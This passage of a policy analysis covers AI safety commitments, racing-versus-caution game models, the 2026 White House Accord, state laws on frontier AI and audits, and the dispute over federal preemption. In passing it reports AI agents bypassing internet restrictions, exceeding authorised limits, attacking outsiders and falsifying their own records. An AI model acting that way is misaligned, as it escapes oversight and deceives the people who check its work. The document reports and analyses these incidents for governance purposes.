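Legal protection for good-faith research helps people who have no contract with the developer. Testers often have to break a company's terms of service to find out how well it catches misuse, because an account with special permission isn't treated the way an attacker's would be. Without protection, they risk a ban or a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to researchers who follow established good practice, so that it doesn't cover real attackers.

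The threat of losing a licence works on auditors only if somebody checks their audits. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors who followed procedures too mechanically to notice larger problems. An AI version would therefore need inspectors who can repeat an audit's tests as well as read its paperwork.

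## Voluntary commitments by companies

Most of the outside checks that frontier developers have accepted so far depend on voluntary commitments. A voluntary commitment is a company's statement that it will or will not do something, although no law requires this.

A company can make a voluntary commitment to the public, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone can complain if the company breaks the commitment, but the company wrote it and can change it alone. A commitment to a government is harder to drop quietly, because officials may control contracts or rules that the company cares about. It can also outlast the government that obtained it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the commitments President Biden's White House secured in 2023 survived the repeal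 of his executive order on AI.

A company can also promise to hold back only as long as its rivals do. Part of OpenAI's framework is conditional in this way, because a clause lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival's careless release. Such a promise protects a company from being put at a disadvantage by being the only cautious one, but the company can apply it properly only if it knows what its rivals are doing, which is difficult because they train their models in private.

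### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to race or to be careful, which means delaying a powerful model until its safeguards work. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The payoffs use an arbitrary scale and cover both profit and the company's share of any disaster.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
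| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

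Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed model is likely to cause an accident and bring lawsuits. A now does better by being careful if B is careful, but still does better by racing if B races. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable once the companies expect them. This is an assurance game, and the outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, caution gives A an average of 3q, and racing gives it 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Caution is therefore the better choice when q is above one half.

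In the assurance game, credible verification only has to inform the companies about each other. Suppose company A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that company B is careful, which is too low for A to be careful itself. An auditor who catches half of the companies that race, and never accuses a careful one, then gives B a clean report. A's estimate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 percent, and A now does better by being careful.

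Information isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rival is careful still gains by racing. Each company could instead promise to be careful until an auditor catches the other racing, and then to race as well. The threat to race is believable because racing is better than being careful alone. If the auditor catches a racer early with probability d, a company that cheats gets 1 when caught and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3d. When d is above one third, this is less than the 3 each company gets if both stay careful.

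The auditor has to catch cheating quickly. If a company that cheats has already secured a payoff of 3 by the time anyone notices, it ends up no worse off than an honest company, even if detection is certain. False accusations can also start a race between two companies that were both being careful.

Trust is harder to sustain with more companies. Suppose one company that races is enough to remove the benefit of caution for everyone, and each rival is careful with an independent probability of 90 percent. The chance that all of them are careful is 59 percent with five rivals and 48 percent with seven, which is too low for caution to be the better choice in the assurance game. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back may also face legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's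 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, but nobody set up a way to monitor them. Seven companies signed in July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing safety results.

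Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other companies 41.

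Some of the high scores mean little. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would do anyway to attract customers. The promise to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest score, 92 percent, but half of the companies scored well because they made no models that generate either. Scores were much lower for rewarding outside reports of flaws (34 percent), and only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence that they shared safety information with the government.

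The protection of model weights did worst. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but this can't be right, because five companies scoring at most two-thirds each would bring the average of all 16 to no more than 21 percent.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without disclosing it. This matters most for weight security, where too much detail could help a thief. But at least one company publicly met each indicator in that category, so the others could probably have disclosed something. The study also does not compare the companies' conduct with what they would have done without signing. Those that signed first scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because their existing practices fitted the commitments better.

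The next large set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The study by Wang and colleagues ended before the frameworks were due, so its scores do not cover them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is far harder to tell whether it has kept the promise about intolerable risks, because the company both defines the intolerable level and measures whether its model has reached it.

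### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, adopted before the Seoul summit, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic has ditched its core AI safety promise*. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026. It had always been free to do so, although a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

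Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its core safety pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy adds that if one company paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would then lead the field and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also argued that no company could contain the most serious risks alone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

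That argument is partly reasonable, since being the only careful company is the worst outcome in both versions of the game. But rivals were just as likely to race in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and the pledge was most valuable when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Its removal is strong evidence that outsiders shouldn't rely on a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes a burden.

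In the same week, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or lose its government contract. The dispute was about military use, while Anthropic said it changed its policy because of competition and the limits of what one company can do. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show that one caused the other.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set the goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and completed it early, on 6 October. The goal was specific, but Anthropic chose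 it and judged its own success, and a developer can meet every goal of this kind without ever having to stop training.

### Pauses that no law required

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed valuable work without a legal order. The first case was OpenAI's two-week pause in August, after the Hugging Face attack. In September, after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within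 its authorised limits.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic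 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These decisions show that some restraint is possible despite competition. They are much weaker evidence that companies would restrain themselves when they had more to lose by it. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked outsiders or escaped restrictions, when it had lawsuits and investigations to worry about. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. By 1 December AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one release had not stopped OpenAI from developing more capable models.

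Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because it came before the model had failed and less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. But it was planned to last only about six weeks, and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's launches "costly", but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may not punish a short pause, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

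Outsiders also see only the pauses that companies announce, not the cases in which safety staff asked for a delay and were overruled.

Neither version of the two-company game explains these short pauses, because a company that is careful alone gets a payoff of 0 in both. The true payoff is probably higher for a delay of a few weeks, and a company may gain from caution whatever its rivals do. For a halt of many months, the companies' statements fit the assurance game. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for a slower pace, and Anthropic cited its rivals' actions to explain its change of policy.

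But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say much the same, since it too prefers mutual caution to a race. Companies' willingness to accept checks that would expose cheating is better evidence. Both companies have let in embedded evaluators, though OpenAI has done so on narrower terms, and this is slight evidence that they are in an assurance game. Other developers may be in a different game, and if one of them would gain by racing alone, the others' goodwill won't stop it.

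### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The largest joint commitment of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which some documents call SpaceXAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, the founder of Amazon and executives from Palantir attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

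The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
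- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

No layer requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text applies the four layers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but it has no effect on companies that didn't sign.

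On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government. After its first meeting, Clayton said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He described the government as "the cop on the beat" and said the task force was considering mandatory reporting of incidents. As one example, he cited tests in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports.

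The first dates for carrying out the Accord came on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of them:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
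| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, fit the businesses that make them, and let the public verify that companies have kept them. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, because it sets a date, 31 December, by which a company must have an auditor. Its promises fit the businesses poorly, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same ones as OpenAI. The companies have promised to tell the public about the process for internal controls, but not to release what their auditors find.

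The first deadline could also produce weak audits. Six companies had four weeks to hire auditors, and only a handful of groups are qualified. Some companies, such as Anthropic, already have evaluators. The others may turn to general consulting firms, which the Accord's wording seems to allow.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary promise can expose a company to legal action if it misleads people. Regulators and private parties can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act if a listed company departs from its public commitments so far that it materially misleads investors. Arnold & Porter list both risks for the Accord's signatories. Anthropic has been more exposed to SEC action since its shares began trading on 19 November.

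A company's legal risk depends heavily on how it words its promises. If a company announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls, and no auditor has, the statement is false and a regulator can prove it. A company that says it "aims" to hold a committee meeting has said very little that could turn out to be false. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February, is also legally safer than one that quietly breaks it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore encourages companies to keep specific promises, but it also gives them a reason to make vague ones or none at all.

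Customers can also write these promises into contracts. If large buyers demanded the Accord's four layers from their suppliers, and made those suppliers demand the same from their own suppliers, its requirements could extend to Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign. And if most leading developers hire outside auditors, someone harmed by a model could argue in court that a developer without one failed to take reasonable care, even if that developer had never signed a commitment.

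Legislators can also copy a promise into a statute, as California did with safety frameworks. The Accord leaves this open, saying that it may make sense "over time" to write its steps into law. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act now before Congress already includes many of the same principles. Amodei argued in his November essay that law is the only way to ensure widespread compliance, and he wants it to cover models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

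Copying the Accord word for word would achieve little, because legislators would still have to decide who may audit, who receives the report, and what a company must do after a bad one.

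## State laws on disclosure and audits, and the dispute over federal preemption

Three states have written some of these promises into law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

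### Publishing a framework, following it and proving it

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow it, and to have an outsider check that it did. Suppose a company promises in its framework to allow 14 days of outside testing for biological dangers before each release, then releases a model after nine days. If the law requires only publication, the company has complied, because it published the framework. If the law also requires the company to follow its framework, the early release is a violation, but the state's attorney general still has to discover it, and the evidence is in the company's files. If the law requires an audit as well, an outsider has to check the testing dates.

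California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois will also require an audit. The comparison below is based on the texts of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the version that the state Senate engrossed, but a summary of the signed Act in National Law Review matches it on audits, deadlines and penalties.

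| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Same |
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
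| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
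| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except the framework and audit |

The laws are alike because the later two copied the first. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's law still differs in a few ways. The state's new AI office, part of its financial regulator, can write further reporting rules without a new statute, and large developers must pay for the office.

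Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical incidents. But in all three laws the main fines apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but would not face these fines.

The incident rules are also narrower than they sound. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would probably not have to report a spy who quietly copied its frontier model. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it would have to qualify under a different category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. That category excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires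 a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. METR found that some of the agents had falsified their own records, so a regulator could argue that the attack qualifies, but OpenAI could dispute almost every part of that argument.

### How the Illinois audit works

From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing, though frontier AI has no settled equivalent of those standards.

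Illinois doesn't license auditors or assign them to developers. The developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and may hire it again every year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, so an arrangement like Arthur Andersen's with Enron could be lawful. Even Gujarat's old rules, which let many false reports through, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

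The auditor has better access, since the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. These precautions make theft harder, but they leave the auditor with fewer records that a second team could use to check the audit.

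The auditor's report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and audits. The Act doesn't define this phrase. Courts in other fields generally apply it to someone who has met a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. Suppose a framework promised 40 safety tests in a year and the developer ran 39. If the missing test was a repeat on a slightly altered model, most auditors would probably find substantial compliance. If it was the only biological test of the developer's strongest model, a good auditor should not, though another might point out that the developer ran 97.5 percent of the promised tests.

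The report must also describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and list the methods used and any conflicts of interest. An auditor could report a material deviation and still find substantial compliance. A bad report carries no penalty by itself. The attorney general can fine a developer for not having an audit or for departing from its own framework, but would have to prove the departure in court.

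Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act gives state officials only the redacted copy, even on request, although another summary in National Law Review says they receive the full report. The Act also exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain full reports in some other way.

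The redactions are probably the weakest part of the scheme. The company criticised in the report decides what to remove, and the Act gives officials no procedure for reviewing its choices. Anthropic's voluntary terms let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Illinois auditors have no such right, and the developer may bind them to confidentiality.

### Passing with a weak framework

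The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied mainly with a framework that the developer itself wrote, so a company could pass with a weak framework. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, describes the audit as an examination of model risks and mitigations, but the statute requires less than that.

That document must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. The Act sets no minimum for any of them. A company could write a framework that treats a model as dangerous only if it can design and produce a new pathogen without human help, promise that senior managers will then "consider appropriate measures", and commit to outside testing "where useful". The framework would cover thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, and the company could comply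 with it fully while doing very little. A competitor that promised 14 days of outside testing and did only 13 would have to explain the deviation.

Some parts of the Act limit this. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk makes it hard for a company to claim that only disasters with 10,000 deaths matter. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages the risk, so it can't describe a weak framework as a strict one. It must publish the framework and justify any material change within 30 days, which lets customers and journalists compare companies. But the auditor's recommendations need only cover how to comply better, and an auditor who thought the thresholds were far too high would have no duty to say so.

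New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics, which at least rules out the vaguest descriptions. A stronger remedy is for a regulator to set minimum contents. The federal FRONTIER Act would require a regulator to do this within 180 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's two lead sponsors.

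### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what it gains by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the state detects and punishes the violation, F is the fine, and G is the gain.

Take a developer with revenue of $30 billion a year, or about $3.4 million an hour. The highest state fine for a single violation, $3 million, is less than an hour's revenue. Suppose the developer's framework requires another week of tests before it releases a new model. The model would raise sales by 5 percent, and half of the extra revenue would be profit. Skipping the tests then gains the company about $14.4 million:

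($30 billion ÷ 52) × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ $14.4 million

If the chance of punishment is 25 percent, a $3 million fine has an expected cost of $750,000, about a nineteenth of the gain. A fine of that size would not deter the company even if punishment were certain. At a 25 percent chance, the fine would have to be about $58 million to deter it.

An attorney general could reach that figure by counting many violations. In New York or Illinois, 20 violations could cost $58 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 19. In California, it would take 58 violations to reach the same total. But the laws don't specify whether one early release is a single violation or a separate one for each missed test or each day on sale, and the company's lawyers would argue that it is a single violation. The FRONTIER Act would count each day separately, at up to $1 million a day, so a violation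 that lasted two months could reach that figure.

State fines work better for duties that are cheap to meet and easy to check. A developer that skipped the Illinois audit would have no report to publish, so the state would almost certainly notice. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. Fines of $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year would probably cost the developer more than the audits. The fines should get reports published, but they do much less to stop a company from secretly cutting a week of testing.

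### Reputation, lawsuits and employees

A company that commits a violation can also lose customers and have to pay legal fees and damages. If L stands for these losses, the condition becomes p × (F + L) > G. With L at $100 million, the developer in the example would obey if the chance of detection were above 14 percent (14.4 ÷ 103). Losses of that size are plausible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, which may drop a supplier after a scandal. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 30 percent would now lead the company to obey, though it made no difference when the fine was the only cost.

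Employees are the most likely source of that extra detection. California protects those who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors every quarter what was reported. These rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who saw someone loosen a filter would have to rely on general employment law. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section, although Mondaq reports that all three states have one.

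Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation and its anonymous reporting channel, but not the rule that makes the company prove its reasons for a dismissal. The Illinois Act protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An employee who tells the auditor that a test report is misleading is therefore less clearly protected than one who tells the attorney general. This seems like an oversight, since the Illinois Act is the only one of these laws that requires audits.

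Private lawsuits add some pressure. Victims can't sue under the New York or Illinois Act, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. But the laws leave other legal duties in place, so someone harmed by a model could sue for negligence and use the developer's framework as evidence of the precautions the company itself thought necessary. This risk also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

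Lawsuits and lost customers mostly follow harm or publicity, so they do little about violations that stay secret. An audit can expose such violations before anyone is hurt, as long as the finding is not redacted.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill.

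President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and a month later he signed Executive Order 14365 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law, so the states' laws stayed in force. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order (PYMNTS, 2026, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*).

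The order also called for a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The statement would explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers if it makes the company's model give less accurate answers. This argument might succeed against some laws on discrimination by AI systems. It applies poorly to SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework, report an incident or let in an auditor without changing any of the model's answers. A policy statement also gives only the agency's view of the law, which a court can reject.

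Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that overrode state laws before he persuaded Trahan, according to LawAI. In their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, they offered federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of model development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

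### The clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, has a preemption clause that is narrower but has no end date. The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

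The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but it is less clear whether the clause would preempt each law in full. The word "new" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or only those that states adopt later. SB 53 might survive under the second reading.

The clause covers state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, so it plainly reaches the duty to publish a framework and the Illinois audit. A duty to follow the framework falls in none of these areas, and California could argue that this duty survives, along with its protections for whistleblowers. A state could perhaps even require a particular safeguard, since the clause doesn't list safety requirements as such. Developers would reply that Congress meant to occupy the field, and a court might agree. If the sponsors want to remove these laws completely, they should say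 so in the text, because the clause as written would probably lead to years of litigation.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that month that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte had not signed on. The change would make the federal law a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, a floor would override California's 15-day deadline but still let a state require a report within 48 hours, while a ceiling would override every state deadline.

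A federal floor helps developers much less than a ceiling would. A company that meets the federal rule already meets any weaker state rule of the same kind, so removing the weaker rule mostly saves duplicate paperwork. A floor is also hard to apply. California's law has a slower incident deadline than New York's but stronger protection for employees, and a court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. Comparing single clauses seems better, because otherwise a state could lose several strong provisions because of one weak one.

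### The cases for one rule and for many

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that companies need one clear standard in place of what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). There is also a democratic argument for a federal standard, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and a rule in California therefore affects people in Ohio who had no vote on it. A federal agency can probably also afford more expertise than the Illinois emergency management agency, which will receive that state's reports.

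The three state laws do not yet form much of a patchwork. They share their definitions, thresholds and most of their duties, and Mondaq concludes that a company can meet all of them with a single compliance programme. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and wrote that the three states were beginning to create a "de facto national framework". Each law also lets a developer meet at least its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if state officials designate one. Illinois extends this to the rest of its Act if the federal rule requires equivalent audits.

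The complaint would be much stronger if a dozen states each required their own audit, because the few groups qualified to do these audits would spend much of their time answering similar questions for different attorneys general. That is a good argument for states to accept a common audit, but a weaker one for stopping them from legislating.

Supporters of state action say states have to act while Congress doesn't. Newsom defended SB 53 partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A single national rule would also depend on whoever enforces it, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general enforce some of the federal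 duties.

States can also try out rules that Congress could later copy or avoid, although they learn little from passing nearly identical laws. The Illinois audit requirement is the main exception, and it could show whether qualified auditors exist, what they charge and how much companies redact. The first audits are not due until 2028, so a federal ceiling passed in 2027 would end the trial before it produced any reports, unless Congress delayed preemption of the audit requirement or adopted a similar one itself.

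### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

The result makes a federal ceiling much less likely. In June, Axios expected a Democratic House to start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act will also lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

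Passing a federal floor would still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump has demanded a single standard, and a floor that leaves California free to go further is close to the opposite. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Jung argued before the election that preemption would require a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Almost any federal AI law would now require such a compromise.

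State legislatures face fewer obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and those attorneys general could bring cases under general consumer law even without a frontier AI statute. If several of these states wrote their own audit rules before Congress acted, companies would have a much stronger argument against a patchwork of state rules than they have today.

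## Licensing private organisations to verify safety

When audits begin in Illinois in 2028, the auditor will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework. Legislators who want someone to judge whether the framework is good enough can give the job to a government agency or license private organisations to do it. California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have both turned to private bodies, which they call independent verification organisations.

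### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed rules, while an industry that regulates itself isn't accountable to the public. In their scheme, the government decides what result it wants, licenses private regulators and requires every company to hire one. The private regulators compete to find better or cheaper ways to get the result. The government checks whether they succeed and withdraws licences from those that don't.

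| | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the tests | What the checker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | Government | Government | Whether the company obeyed the government's rules |
| Ordinary audit | Whoever wrote the standard | Mostly whoever wrote the standard | Whether the company met the standard |
| Regulatory market | Government | The licensed verifier | Whether the company achieves the government's goal |

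An ordinary auditor must apply a standard even if they think it is too weak, whereas a licensed verifier can replace a test as soon as advances in models make it inadequate, without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee. This flexibility is an advantage, but it also means that a private organisation's choice of method determines how strict the law is in practice.

### California's two statutes

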